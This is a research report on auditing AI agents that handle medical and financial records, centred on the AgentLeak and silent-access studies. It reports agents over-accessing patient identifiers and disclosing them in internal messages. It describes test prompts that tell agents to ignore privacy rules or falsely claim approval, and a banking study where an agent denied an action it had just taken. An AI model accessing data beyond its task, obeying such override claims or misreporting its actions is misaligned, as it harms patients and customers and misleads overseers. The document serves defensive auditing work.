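# Auditing AI agents that handle medical and financial records: legal duties, evidence and regulators' positions

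## How records move between AI agents, and what an audit can look at

An agentic system is software in which one or more language models plan steps, call other programs and act on the results, with little or no human approval of each step. If asked to book a follow-up visit and check the patient's insurance, it can look up the record, query the insurer, find a free slot and write the confirmation, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text to the user. Hospitals, insurers, banks and brokers now use such systems on records that privacy and financial laws protect, so they need a way to find out afterwards what the software read and where it sent that information.

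Many of these systems divide the work among several agents. In a coordinator-worker arrangement, a coordinating agent receives the task, splits it into parts and sends each part to a worker agent with instructions and some data. The worker does its part, often by calling a tool such as a records database, and reports back. The coordinator then combines the reports into a result.

Those delegation messages matter for privacy because of the data they carry. In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which fields one program passes to another. Here a language model composes each message at the time, and it may include a whole record simply because it has access to it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which presents a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, examined five widely used toolkits for building such systems and found little in their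 default settings to restrict what agents share. In CrewAI, messages between agents carry the full context of the task. MetaGPT makes messages visible to every agent in the workflow, and AutoGPT lets any step read any stored data.

### The seven channels

A channel is a path by which data passes between the parts of a system or leaves it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven.

1. Final output: what the system delivers to a user, a customer or an outside party, such as a letter or a completed form.
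2. Inter-agent messages: what agents send one another when they delegate work or report back.
3. Tool inputs: the data that an agent sends to another program when it calls it.
4. Tool outputs: the data that the program returns.
5. Shared memory: what agents store for later steps, and sometimes for later sessions with other users.
6. System logs: the running record of the system's activity, which may include full prompts and replies.
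7. Stored files: documents and records that the system creates and leaves behind.

The benchmark classes inter-agent messages and shared memory as internal channels and the other five as external, because those five cross the system's boundary, where filters already exist. But the software system's boundary may not match the company's. If an outside vendor runs one of the agents, an "internal" message to that agent leaves the hospital, just as an email to the vendor would.

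A single request can put data into most of these channels. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an example in a blog post for public-sector customers. A caseworker asks an agent to evaluate a request for a scan of the lower back. The request contains a member number, a diagnosis and a procedure. The agent calls a tool to check eligibility, and the tool returns the full member record, including the Social Security number, address and claims history, although the caseworker needed only the coverage status and the network. A search of the policy documents then returns a case note that someone had uploaded by mistake, with unrelated patient data. The agent's answer repeats identifiers that nobody requested, its memory keeps the context for the next turn, and the logs store copies of all of it.

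AWS sells the products it recommends, and it offers its story as an illustration, without measuring how often any of this happens. But the mechanism is ordinary enough. Database tools commonly return whole records because their builders expected a human to read the relevant line and ignore the rest. An agent takes the entire reply into its working text and can then pass on any part of it.

### Checking the output and checking the channels

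Output-level review checks only what the system finally delivers, and most privacy filters for language models also work on that final output. A channel-level audit records and examines what passes through each channel, including those that no user sees.

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe one run of a health care workflow in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but had earlier sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent when delegating a check to it. A reviewer who read only the confirmation would have passed it. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to open the delegation message and know what the verification agent needed for its check. In the benchmark's tests, inter-agent messages leaked much more often than final outputs did.

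Channel-level auditing is harder because one task can generate dozens of messages, tool calls and memory operations, and each kind needs its own rule about what data it may contain. It also creates a privacy risk, because a log that captures every message in full is another copy of the record. AWS proposes masking identifiers before the log is stored, then scanning the stored logs for any that were missed. Replacing a Social Security number with a label for its type, rather than deleting it without a trace, preserves most of what an auditor wants, which is evidence that the number passed through the channel.

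The seven channels also leave out the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Green and colleagues, who found that this reasoning often contains sensitive data even when the answer looks safe. Unless the operator logs the reasoning, a channel-level audit will miss that data too.

### Three meanings of "audit"

Regulators, engineers and accountants use the word "audit" for different activities, and a firm can do one of them well while neglecting the others.

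In its narrowest sense, "audit" means keeping logs. An audit log records who or what took which action on which data, and when. A firm that keeps one has evidence, even if nobody reviews it.

Reviewing the logs takes its own staff and tools, so a hospital could archive them without anyone reviewing them. The AWS design lists archiving and monitoring as separate controls. The first keeps the logs for six years in storage that even the system's most privileged administrator cannot alter. The second is continuous monitoring, with dashboards that count refused tool calls, blocked outputs, failed authorisations and human rejections of the agent's proposals, and alerts for unusual counts.

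An audit can also be an examination by an outsider, such as a regulator's inspector, an independent assessor or a large client. Outside examiners can interview staff and run their own tests, but they can reconstruct a past run only from what the firm kept. If nobody logged the messages between agents, examiners cannot recover them later.

Each of these activities can apply to outputs or to channels. A lender that keeps every decision letter for years has logs, but only of its final outputs.

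### Data minimisation and confidentiality

The usual standard for judging whether a message between two agents contains too much data is data minimisation. Under this principle, an organisation should collect, use and share only the data that a purpose requires. For example, an agent that schedules appointments needs a patient's name and preferred times, but not their diagnosis history or Social Security number.

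El Yagoubi and colleagues turn the principle into a test. *V* is the full set of sensitive fields in a case, and *A* is the smaller set that the task requires. A leak occurs when a field in *V* but not in *A* appears in a channel. The permitted set can differ by channel, so a field may be allowed in a message between agents but not in a stored file.

Confidentiality is a different aim from minimisation, and means keeping data from people who have no right to it. Suppose two agents run on the same hospital's servers, behind the same firewall, and one sends the other a full chart to book a room. No outsider has seen the chart, so confidentiality is intact, but the hospital has failed to minimise the data it shared. A message can also breach confidentiality by going to the wrong address, even if it holds only the name and diagnosis that the task requires.

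Confidentiality controls do little for data minimisation. Encryption protects a record in storage, but the agent has to read it unencrypted to work on it. Access rights usually depend on a person's role. AWS points out that a caseworker's role may allow access to eligibility data, but it does not let the caseworker tell an agent to reveal the coverage status and withhold the claims history. The AWS design addresses this by using tools that return only the fields the job requires.

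Internal sharing can create a privacy risk because software multiplies copies of a record. Each extra copy in a memory store or a log is one more thing for a thief or a curious employee to find, possibly long after the task has ended. It is still reasonable to question whether internal sharing is itself a privacy failure. A human clerk who opens a chart to book a room also sees more than the booking needs, and few people would call that a leak, though reading the chart doesn't create extra copies. El Yagoubi and colleagues partly concede the point by separating three stages: exposure, when an agent processes data internally; leakage, when data crosses a boundary against the rules for that channel; and real harm, when someone unauthorised gets hold of it. Their benchmark measures leakage as a stand-in for possible harm. Legal limits on internal sharing also vary. For example, the minimum necessary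 standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has an exception for treatment.

### Two workflows: a hospital and a lender

Two constructed examples show where these channels are in practice. The hospital example adapts the AWS case, describing it from the requesting side. The lender example is based on the kinds of data in the benchmark's finance scenarios, which include credit underwriting.

A hospital doctor orders a scan of a patient's lower back, and the patient's insurer requires prior authorisation, meaning it must approve the scan beforehand. The hospital's coordinating agent delegates two tasks to other agents. A records agent searches the health-record database for the relevant history. A criteria agent, which a vendor runs on its own servers, compares the case with the insurer's policy, which in the AWS example requires six weeks of conservative treatment first. The coordinating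 agent then drafts the request, a nurse approves it, and a submission tool sends it to the insurer. The request needs the patient's name, date of birth, member number, diagnosis, proposed procedure and treatment so far. The database also holds the patient's Social Security number, home address, claims history, unrelated diagnoses and years of clinical notes.

A customer has applied to the lender for a loan. A coordinating agent delegates to three others. The credit-file agent obtains a credit bureau report and the customer's history with the lender. The income agent checks the stated salary against payslips and bank transactions. The letter agent drafts an approval or a refusal, which a loan officer reads and signs. In the process, the system handles the customer's name, address, date of birth, Social Security number, account numbers, credit score, income, employer, investments, transactions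 and the number of the card used to pay the application fee. The income agent needs only a few of these, and the letter agent needs even fewer. Bank transactions need particular care because payments to a clinic or a church can reveal health or religious information that a lender has no reason to know.

| Channel | Hospital: request to the insurer | Lender: decision on a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The request, with identity, diagnosis, procedure and treatment so far | The letter, with name, address, decision and main reasons |
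| Inter-agent messages | Between the coordinating agent and the records agent; between the coordinating agent and the vendor's criteria agent | Between the coordinating agent and the credit-file, income and letter agents |
| Tool inputs | Patient identifier to the health-record database; the request to the submission tool | Name, date of birth and Social Security number to the credit bureau |
| Tool outputs | Chart entries, notes, unrelated diagnoses | Credit report and score, account history, transactions |
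| Shared memory | Case summary and treatment history | Verified income, score, open questions |
| System logs | Prompts, tool calls and replies at the hospital; a separate set at the vendor | Prompts, tool calls and replies, including draft reasons for refusal |
| Stored files | Copy of the request and its attachments | Payslips, credit report, drafts of the letter |

The hospital can record what it sends to the criteria agent and what comes back, but it needs the vendor's logs, and a contract that gives it access to them, to see what happens in between.

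### How widely health care and finance use agents

Figures on the use of AI agents in health care are patchy. In December 2025, HIT Consultant (2025) reported that KLAS Research, a firm that studies health care technology, had found only one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed. Seven months later, HIT Consultant (2026) cited a survey in which 37% of health systems used generative AI in billing and claims work, and 45% applied AI to insurers' denials. Neither percentage measures the use of agents specifically. NVIDIA's *From Radiology to Drug Discovery, Survey Reveals AI Is Delivering Clear Return* reported that 47% of respondents were using or assessing agents, but the chip maker has an interest in the result, and its respondents included drug companies and device makers as well as hospitals.

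On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey on the subject. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. A lender whose agents gather information and draft documents for an officer to sign is therefore closer to current practice than one that lets agents make the decisions.

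The 80% figure needs some caution because Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that claims of adoption rest on no clear definition, and because the firms that answered the survey may differ from the rest of the industry. The survey's findings on oversight are more relevant to auditing. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, so many financial firms have the same difficulty with vendors as the hospital. In the full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and only around half tested their systems for leakage.

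## The AgentLeak experiment: what a check of final outputs misses

El Yagoubi and colleagues designed the AgentLeak benchmark to find runs in which sensitive data passes through a channel that nobody reads, while the final output looks clean. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in health care, finance, law and corporate work. The health care tasks include processing insurance claims and handling laboratory results, and the finance tasks include portfolio management and disputed transactions.

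Each scenario comes with a task, a set of tools and a "vault" of sensitive data, most of it invented. The median vault holds 29 fields, of which the task requires three. Two specialists in the relevant domain, such as health care compliance officers or financial auditors, rated every field from 1 (definitely not required) to 4 (definitely required). A field was permitted only if both rated it at least 3.

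Half of the scenarios are benign, meaning that nobody tries to extract data. The other half simulate an attack through either outside content that the agents read or a compromised part of the system.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran the scenarios on five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model attempted each scenario once as a single agent and once as a coordinator-worker pair. After the researchers excluded 21 attempts that timed out or left incomplete records, 4,979 remained. The main results cover three of the seven channels: final outputs, inter-agent messages and shared memory.

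### How the benchmark detects a leak

A run leaks if, for at least one vault field *v* outside the permitted set and at least one channel *C*,

sim(*v*, content(*C*)) > τ

Here "sim" measures how closely the channel's content matches the field, and τ is a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.72. A single unneeded field in one message counts as a leak, so a message with an unneeded phone number counts the same as one with a complete medical history. The main results do not measure severity.

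The detector first searches for unique marker strings that the researchers planted in the data, then for recognisable formats such as Social Security numbers and diagnosis codes. Finally, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judges whether the text discloses a field in different words, for example by mentioning treatment for diabetes without giving the code. On 1,000 labelled segments, the model missed 7.4% of the leaks, and the full detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean segments. A specialist reviewed 100 of the flagged leaks and agreed with 94.

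El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks. But false alarms raise the rates, and any of a run's several segments can trigger one. If a clean run had five segments and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 22%. The real effect was probably smaller. The detector flagged only 3.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final outputs, including real leaks, so it must have raised fewer false alarms than in the test, at least on those outputs.

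The definition of a permitted field is a bigger worry. The permitted set is supposed to vary by channel, but El Yagoubi and colleagues elsewhere treat everything in the vault as unauthorised for internal sharing. If the detector applied that stricter rule, it would count a delegation message containing only the patient's name as a leak.

### What leaked, and how much an output check would miss

In the two-agent runs, final outputs leaked 27.2% of the time, inter-agent messages 68.8% and shared memory 46.7%. In 2,076 runs, the final output leaked nothing but one of the internal channels did.

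El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that output-only audits "miss 41.7% of violations", but this misdescribes their number. An output check would have missed 2,076 leaking runs, which is 41.7% of all 4,979 runs, including those in which nothing leaked. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so the check would have missed 60.5% of the leaking runs, a stronger finding than the one they reported. Even the corrected figure is a share of runs, not violations, because one run can contain many violations and the researchers recorded only whether each channel had leaked.

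The same correction works for each domain. Runs with a leaking output and runs with only an internal leak don't overlap, so adding the two counts gives the total number of runs with a leak.

| Domain | Final output leaked | Output clean, internal channel leaked | Any leak | Share of leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 24.7% | 62.4% | 87.1% | 71.6% |
| Finance | 19.8% | 44.9% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
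| Law | 35.0% | 34.9% | 69.9% | 49.9% |
| Corporate | 29.3% | 24.6% | 53.9% | 45.6% |
| All | 27.2% | 41.7% | 68.9% | 60.5% |

Final outputs leaked least in finance of the four domains, but a lender that checked only its letters would still have missed more than two-thirds of the runs that leaked data.

Leak rates varied more between models than between domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of inter-agent messages, and Mistral Large leaked most, in 47.5% and 96.2%. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with 17.2% for outputs and 76.8% for messages. Switching to a model with lower leak rates reduces leaks in both places, but an output check then catches a smaller share of the leaks that remain. It would have missed 88% of Claude's leaking runs, compared with 51% of Mistral's.

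Moving from one agent to two had a similar effect. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of outputs, and pairs in 27.2%. A firm that switched to pairs and monitored only their outputs would have seen an improvement, even though the share of runs with a leak somewhere had risen to 68.9%. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the pairs also received more structured prompts, which may explain some of the drop in output leaks.

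The results also suggest that an auditor with limited time should look at the messages, which alone would have revealed nearly all of the leaking runs. Messages leaked in 68.8% of runs, and at least one of the three channels (messages, shared memory and output) leaked in 68.9%. Every run in which shared memory leaked also had a leak in a message or in the output. The study tested tool inputs and system logs only on a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of those scenarios, depending on the model, and the logs leaked even more often.

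### Filters and what they cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several existing defences on a smaller set of benign scenarios. A filter on final outputs reduced leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31% because internal messages never pass through the filter. Instructions in the prompt to protect privacy reduced output leaks from 48% to 19% and internal leaks only from 31% to 29%.

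The researchers then built a prototype filter that masked any field outside the permitted set before it reached an internal message or memory store. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents' task completion rate also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received data they needed. With so few scenarios, the true drop in completion could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percentage points.

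A hospital is unlikely to match that result. The prototype had a list of permitted fields that specialists had drawn up in advance for each scenario, and nobody has such a list for every task a hospital's agents might attempt. Without one, the obvious fallback is to block all sensitive data, but in 50 other scenarios where agents could share none, they completed only 35% to 65% of their tasks.

A filter can do better if it checks who will receive the message. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios and tested a filter that checks whether each recipient is authorised to see a value before masking it. It let through about as many unauthorised disclosures as blanket redaction did (29.3% against 28.3%), but preserved 94.1% of the authorised ones, against 20.5% for redaction. The comparison is weak because only 10 of the 405 test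 scenarios contained any authorised disclosures. The paper also reports that the system with no filter preserved 0% of authorised disclosures, which cannot be right.

In 95.5% of the cases that got past the filter, the detector had never noticed the sensitive value. Before tuning, rules and name-recognition software found about 85% of identifiers such as account numbers in inter-agent messages, but only about 40% in tool inputs and memory writes. They found just 36% of information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or an internal note. Scanning software made for ordinary documents would therefore miss a lot of sensitive data in the channels that an auditor most needs to check.

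Other papers disagree about whether agents must give up usefulness for privacy. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested seven models in conversations with another agent and found that the models that shared more of what the task required also disclosed more of what they should have withheld. No model did well on both. But *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrote tool calls to remove unneeded data, which eliminated the excess in 15 delegation scenarios while the agents still completed every task. It also found that agents put medical details into travel, workplace and financial queries, where a lender, for example, would have no reason to look for them.

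How the restriction works seems to matter. *MNC* (2026) describes a protocol that limits each message to what its recipient needs. One version used 23% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than unrestricted sharing and was slightly faster. Another version, which delegates work to a broker, used 26% more tokens, took 41% longer, and much more often left the coordinating agent unable to continue its plan.

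### Problems with the study

The most serious problem is with the headline figure, which is that inter-agent messages leaked in 68.8% of runs in the main experiment. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four common toolkits on benign scenarios, where messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but their own breakdown rules this out, because messages leaked in 69.3% of that experiment's benign runs and 66.3% of its runs with the strongest attacks. Their test of the prototype filter is also evidence against their explanation. Two-thirds of its scenarios involved attacks, yet internal channels leaked in only 31.5% of runs before the filter was on.

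So something else doubled the rate. The toolkit tests used the study's software for connecting to real products, while the appendix describes a separate script for the main experiment. A difference between the two set-ups seems a likelier cause than attacks, but El Yagoubi and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, a firm that builds on one of those toolkits has at least as much reason to expect a leak rate near 30% as one near 69%.

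The smaller tests also cast doubt on the claim that internal channels always leak more than outputs. In the scenarios used to test defences, outputs leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%). El Yagoubi and colleagues say they chose those scenarios because the tasks involve a lot of disclosure. That could explain why outputs leaked more than in the main experiment, but not why internal channels leaked so much less.

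Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The runs in the breakdown by level of attack add up to 4,949 instead of 4,979. On the project's website, El Yagoubi and colleagues list results for a different set of models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not in the paper. The share of runs in which GPT-4o's outputs leak is 29.4% on the website and 17.2% in the paper. Yet the averages for outputs and messages are the same in both, and the researchers give no explanation.

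The study's claim that 82% of leaks are paraphrases, which pattern-matching would miss, is based on only 226 classified instances (18 planted markers, 24 recognisable identifiers and 184 paraphrases), although some 3,430 runs leaked. When Ogundoyin and Ikram reran the scenarios, exact or pattern matches were enough to identify a disclosure in 57.5% of their 122,220 checks. Their simulated tools inserted values word for word, which made such matches more likely, so the true proportion of paraphrases is still unclear. That proportion affects the price of an audit, because pattern-matching costs far less than having a language model read every message.

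El Yagoubi and colleagues report that about 80% of attacks succeeded, but this figure adds less than it appears to, because they count an attack as successful whenever any sensitive field leaks, and that also happened in most benign runs. They also demonstrate an investment-advice system in which every model leaked data internally but not in its output. That application had deliberate privacy flaws, so the demonstration shows that the detector can find such leaks, but not how common they are.

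The models and teams are also unrepresentative of current systems. All five models date from 2024, and every team had two agents, whereas the lender described earlier uses four.

### Is sharing inside a trusted system a leak at all?

The earlier example of two agents on one hospital's servers suggests an objection to AgentLeak's internal figures. If the hospital also secures the logs and deletes the messages when the task ends, it is hard to name anyone harmed by an unneeded diagnosis in a message. On this view, the figures mostly measure inefficiency, and calling such messages leaks makes them sound like breaches.

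El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish leakage from real harm, and they concede that oversharing may be acceptable if an organisation fully trusts its agents and secures its logs. They still count it as leakage for two reasons. First, data minimisation rules can restrict sharing inside an organisation, so an unneeded message might break the law even if no outsider ever reads it. They base this on a strict reading of the rules, and whether it holds for HIPAA depends on the purpose of the sharing. Second, the extra copies could escape later through a compromised agent or careless logging.

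AgentLeak does not measure that risk, but its results provide weak evidence of it. The final output leaked in 39% of runs with an internal leak and in less than 1% of runs without one. Some of that correlation must come from scenarios and models that were prone to both kinds of leak, so it doesn't prove that internal sharing caused the output leaks. It does suggest that agents are less likely to disclose unneeded data when they receive less of it.

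The objection also assumes that everyone who can use the system may see the same records. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for systems shared by several people in an organisation, where one user's information can reach another through agents' messages or shared memory. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the benchmark has 85 scenarios with four to ten users each. Information could spread in the same way through a hospital assistant that remembers one patient's case while helping a clerk with another patient's, or through a bank's assistant that serves two departments separated by a legal barrier.

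The objection is therefore strongest when the exchange is short-lived and one organisation runs the agents for one user. It is weak for messages to the hospital's criteria agent, because an outside vendor operates that agent.

### Tests of newer models and larger teams

Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiment is the closest thing to a replication, but they tracked one protected field per scenario, used newer models and varied the size of the team from two to ten agents. In their main experiment, between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had at least one unauthorised disclosure, whatever the team's size and structure. But larger teams spread the data further. With seven agents in a hierarchy, the protected field reached at least one of the added agents in about half of the scenarios. The researchers classed every added agent as unauthorised, whereas a real firm would presumably add an agent for a reason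 and let it see some of the data.

Newer models were not reliably better. In the larger teams, GPT-5-mini passed the field to an added agent in 57% to 66% of scenarios, and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9% to 12%. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 2024 models tested in AgentLeak, did so in 21% to 24%. Gemini-3.7-Flash rarely forwarded identifiers such as Social Security numbers, but it forwarded internal notes in 36% of cases and criminal histories in 64%. It would have scored well in an audit that searched only for identifiers.

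The choice of toolkit made an even larger difference. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios with one model in eight toolkits and found leaks in 43.4% of recorded events with AutoGen and 0.3% with Google's Agent Development Kit. Four toolkits were above 20% and the other four below 1%. These rates are per event, so they can't be compared with AgentLeak's per-run rates, but the spread contradicts El Yagoubi and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is much the same everywhere. A low rate doesn't prove good privacy protection, because some toolkits garbled many of the values they passed on. Across all eight toolkits combined, final outputs leaked substantially less than tool calls and messages between agents did, which supports AgentLeak's main finding.

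Single agents show a similar gap between outputs and earlier steps. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, contacts and files. Depending on the model, the final output contained a privacy violation in 24% to 40% of the 62 scenarios, but a violation occurred at some stage in 82% to 94% of them.

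Many of those violations were outside the agent's control. Most occurred because Emma's request contained more than the task needed or because a tool returned too much, as when a search for her meetings also returned a fertility appointment. The researchers had placed the sensitive items where a careless agent would find them, so the rates are a poor guide to how often violations occur in ordinary use. The results do support AWS's approach of using tools that return only what a job requires. The rates also depend on how violations are detected. For GPT-5, a keyword search found violations in 53% of scenarios, and a language model acting as judge found them in 82%.

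Government testers have reached a similar view about final outputs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which tested three unnamed models on 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks. Nobody attacked the agents. Depending on the model and the test, between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. In one task, which involved writing public help articles from internal customer records, one model met every criterion for correctness but only 58.3% of those for handling the data safely.

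The two institutes judged the whole sequence of an agent's actions, which made their test a small-scale channel-level audit. For example, to decide whether an email had disclosed a password, their automated judge read the data the agent sent to the email tool, since the agent's closing message to the user might not mention the disclosure.

Their exercise also shows how much a measured leak rate depends on the test. The institutes agreed on the scenarios, models and scoring criteria, but each built its own software to run them. On the same six scenarios, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore and 35.0% in South Korea. A firm will also use its agents many more times than a tester does, and *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, found that leakage increased when agents repeated the same work.

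## The silent access experiment: patient identifiers read but never shown

AgentLeak measured whether unneeded data turned up in an agentic system's messages, memory and outputs. An agent could also look up data it doesn't need without disclosing it. For example, it could open a patient's identity record, read the Social Security number and then write an answer about kidney function that contains no identifiers. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, call this silent access and ran 374,000 trials to measure how often medical agents do it.

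### How the study detected silent access

The researchers generated 100 patient records with Synthea, an open-source patient simulator. They replaced the direct identifiers with canaries, marker values that look like the originals and are recorded in a registry. A canary phone number in an answer must have come from the tool that returns identifiers.

That tool was one of three the agent could use. A single call to it returned ten fields, including the patient's name, date of birth, Social Security number and address. The other two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results, with identifiers and dates removed. The identifier tool's description always stated that the tool was restricted and listed the purposes that justified using it.

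Five of the nine tasks were clinical questions that an agent could answer without knowing who the patient was: assessing glucose control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four tasks, such as verifying a patient's contact details or insurance membership, required an identifier and tested whether a cautious agent could still do its job.

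The researchers combined these tasks with four access policies, placed in the agent's standing instructions. The loosest required the agent to gather everything it could with every tool. The second was an ordinary prompt for a diagnostic assistant, with no privacy instruction. The third prohibited the agent from accessing direct identifiers unless strictly necessary, and the strictest was a full institutional policy informed by HIPAA's minimum necessary standard.

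They also phrased each clinical request in seven ways. One was a plain request, and in the others the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy rules, told it to retrieve the full record first, or claimed that every tool call already had approval. The tasks that required identifiers used only five of these phrasings. One full set had 22,000 trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus each completed five sets with different wordings, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed only one each because of the cost.

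Each trial had two phases. First the model chose which tools to call, and a server returned the data. Then the model wrote its answer from those results alone, with no further calls allowed. Because both phases had the same run number, the researchers could link each tool call to the answer that followed. Suppose that in *N* trials of clinical questions, the agent fetched identifiers and showed at least one in *a* trials, and fetched them but showed none in *b* trials. Then:

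- needless access rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*
- silent access rate = *b* / *N*
- share of needless access that an output check misses = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

A reviewer who sees only the answers can count *a*, but cannot tell the trials in *b* from those in which the agent fetched no identifiers.

### Results for the five models

The table covers the clinical questions in their original wording. Its first two columns combine three of the four policies, excluding the one that told agents to gather everything. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published rates and counts.

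| Model | Needless access, three policies | Silent access, three policies | Needless access, strictest policy | Share missed by an output check, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | about 4.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.7% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.3% | about 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

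Stricter policies greatly reduced needless access to patient identifiers, but the access that remained was no easier to detect from the agent's answers. Checking those answers would have missed about half of Qwen3.6-Plus's needless access across the three policies, and 93% under the strictest one. A hospital that tightened its policy and judged the result by reading answers would overestimate the improvement.

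GPT-5.5 made no needless calls under the two policies that restricted access to identifiers. When told to gather everything, it fetched identifiers in 20.9% of trials and showed them in only about 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 never made a needless call, even under that instruction. But when told to access identifiers only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the calls that tasks required. A hospital would probably notice skipped calls sooner than needless ones, since a clerk who asks for a phone number and doesn't get one will complain.

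These differences are not a reliable ranking. The two most restrained models ran only once, and the providers' reasoning settings were not the same.

### Which requests led to needless access

Most of the needless access came from requests that few doctors would write. Under the same three policies, the three less restrained models fetched identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the user claimed that every tool call had been approved. The researchers gave all seven phrasings equal weight, so the 24.4% rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary question would lead to needless access.

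Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access occurred when users claimed approval or told the agent to override the policy. Claims of approval accounted for 191 of Qwen3.6-Plus's 216 cases and 60 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 77. In one Qwen case, the model's reasoning acknowledged the restriction but treated the user's instruction as overriding it. The model fetched the identifiers, but its answer contained none of them.

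A doctor is unlikely to make such a claim, but a coordinating agent might. In the hospital workflow described earlier, the records agent gets its instructions from another language model, which could describe a search as approved when nobody has approved it. Lee and colleagues tested only single agents, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

The extra access did not clearly improve the answers. A separate model, GPT-5.4, scored their completeness on a four-point scale without being told whether the agent had fetched identifiers. None of the three models tested showed a difference overall, and the results ruled out average gains larger than about 0.15 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.86 points higher with identifiers when users claimed approval, but a quarter of its answers without identifiers consisted only of tool-call code. A second model's scores agreed only weakly with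 GPT-5.4's, so a small benefit is still possible.

### Vague requests and financial records

The plain requests in this experiment were also precise, which may be why they caused so little trouble. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight domains, including banking and health care, with nobody trying to manipulate the agent. It compared the tools each agent called with the smallest set that would satisfy the literal request. Agents called 1.86 times as many tools as necessary in banking and 1.53 times as many in health care. Across all domains, precise requests led to almost no excess, while vague ones led to 2.7 times the necessary number of calls.

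One user asked for "an update on my finances", and the agent retrieved the checking balance, savings balance, transactions, cards and full account details. The benchmark counts only the checking balance as necessary, which seems too strict for that request. However, human raters judged 71% of a sample of excess calls unwanted and only 12% wanted, which gives the strict standard some support. Zhang and colleagues did not examine final answers, so their study measures needless access but not how much of the needlessly accessed data was never shown to the user.

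They also found that when a list of permitted tools included tools the task didn't need, agents used the extra tools roughly in proportion to their number. A loan officer's role-based access rights work like such a list.

In another banking experiment, the agent's final message was sometimes false. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran 3,120 conversations in a simulated retail bank and scored them from the record of executed actions. In 26% of the 287 conversations that broke a bank rule, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the 14-day withdrawal period and then said it could not cancel because the period had expired, so a reviewer reading the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal.

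The rules in that experiment concerned conduct more than privacy. The 26% is also approximate. Two language models identified the denials, and the customer's scripted reply, which assumed that the agent had refused, may have prompted some of those denials. But Huyut's conclusion that banks should test conduct against the action log doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### A check before each tool call

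A system can also examine a proposed call before the tool runs. To test this, Lee and colleagues took 5,188 identifier-tool calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy, of which 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were required. They ran these calls through three versions of a check, none of which had access to the identifiers.

| Who or what decides | Needless calls wrongly allowed | Required calls wrongly blocked |
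|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reviewing its own proposals | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

With no check, 3.72% of the clinical trials involved silent access. DeepSeek's review of its own proposals cut the rate to about 0.02%, and the other two versions cut it to zero.

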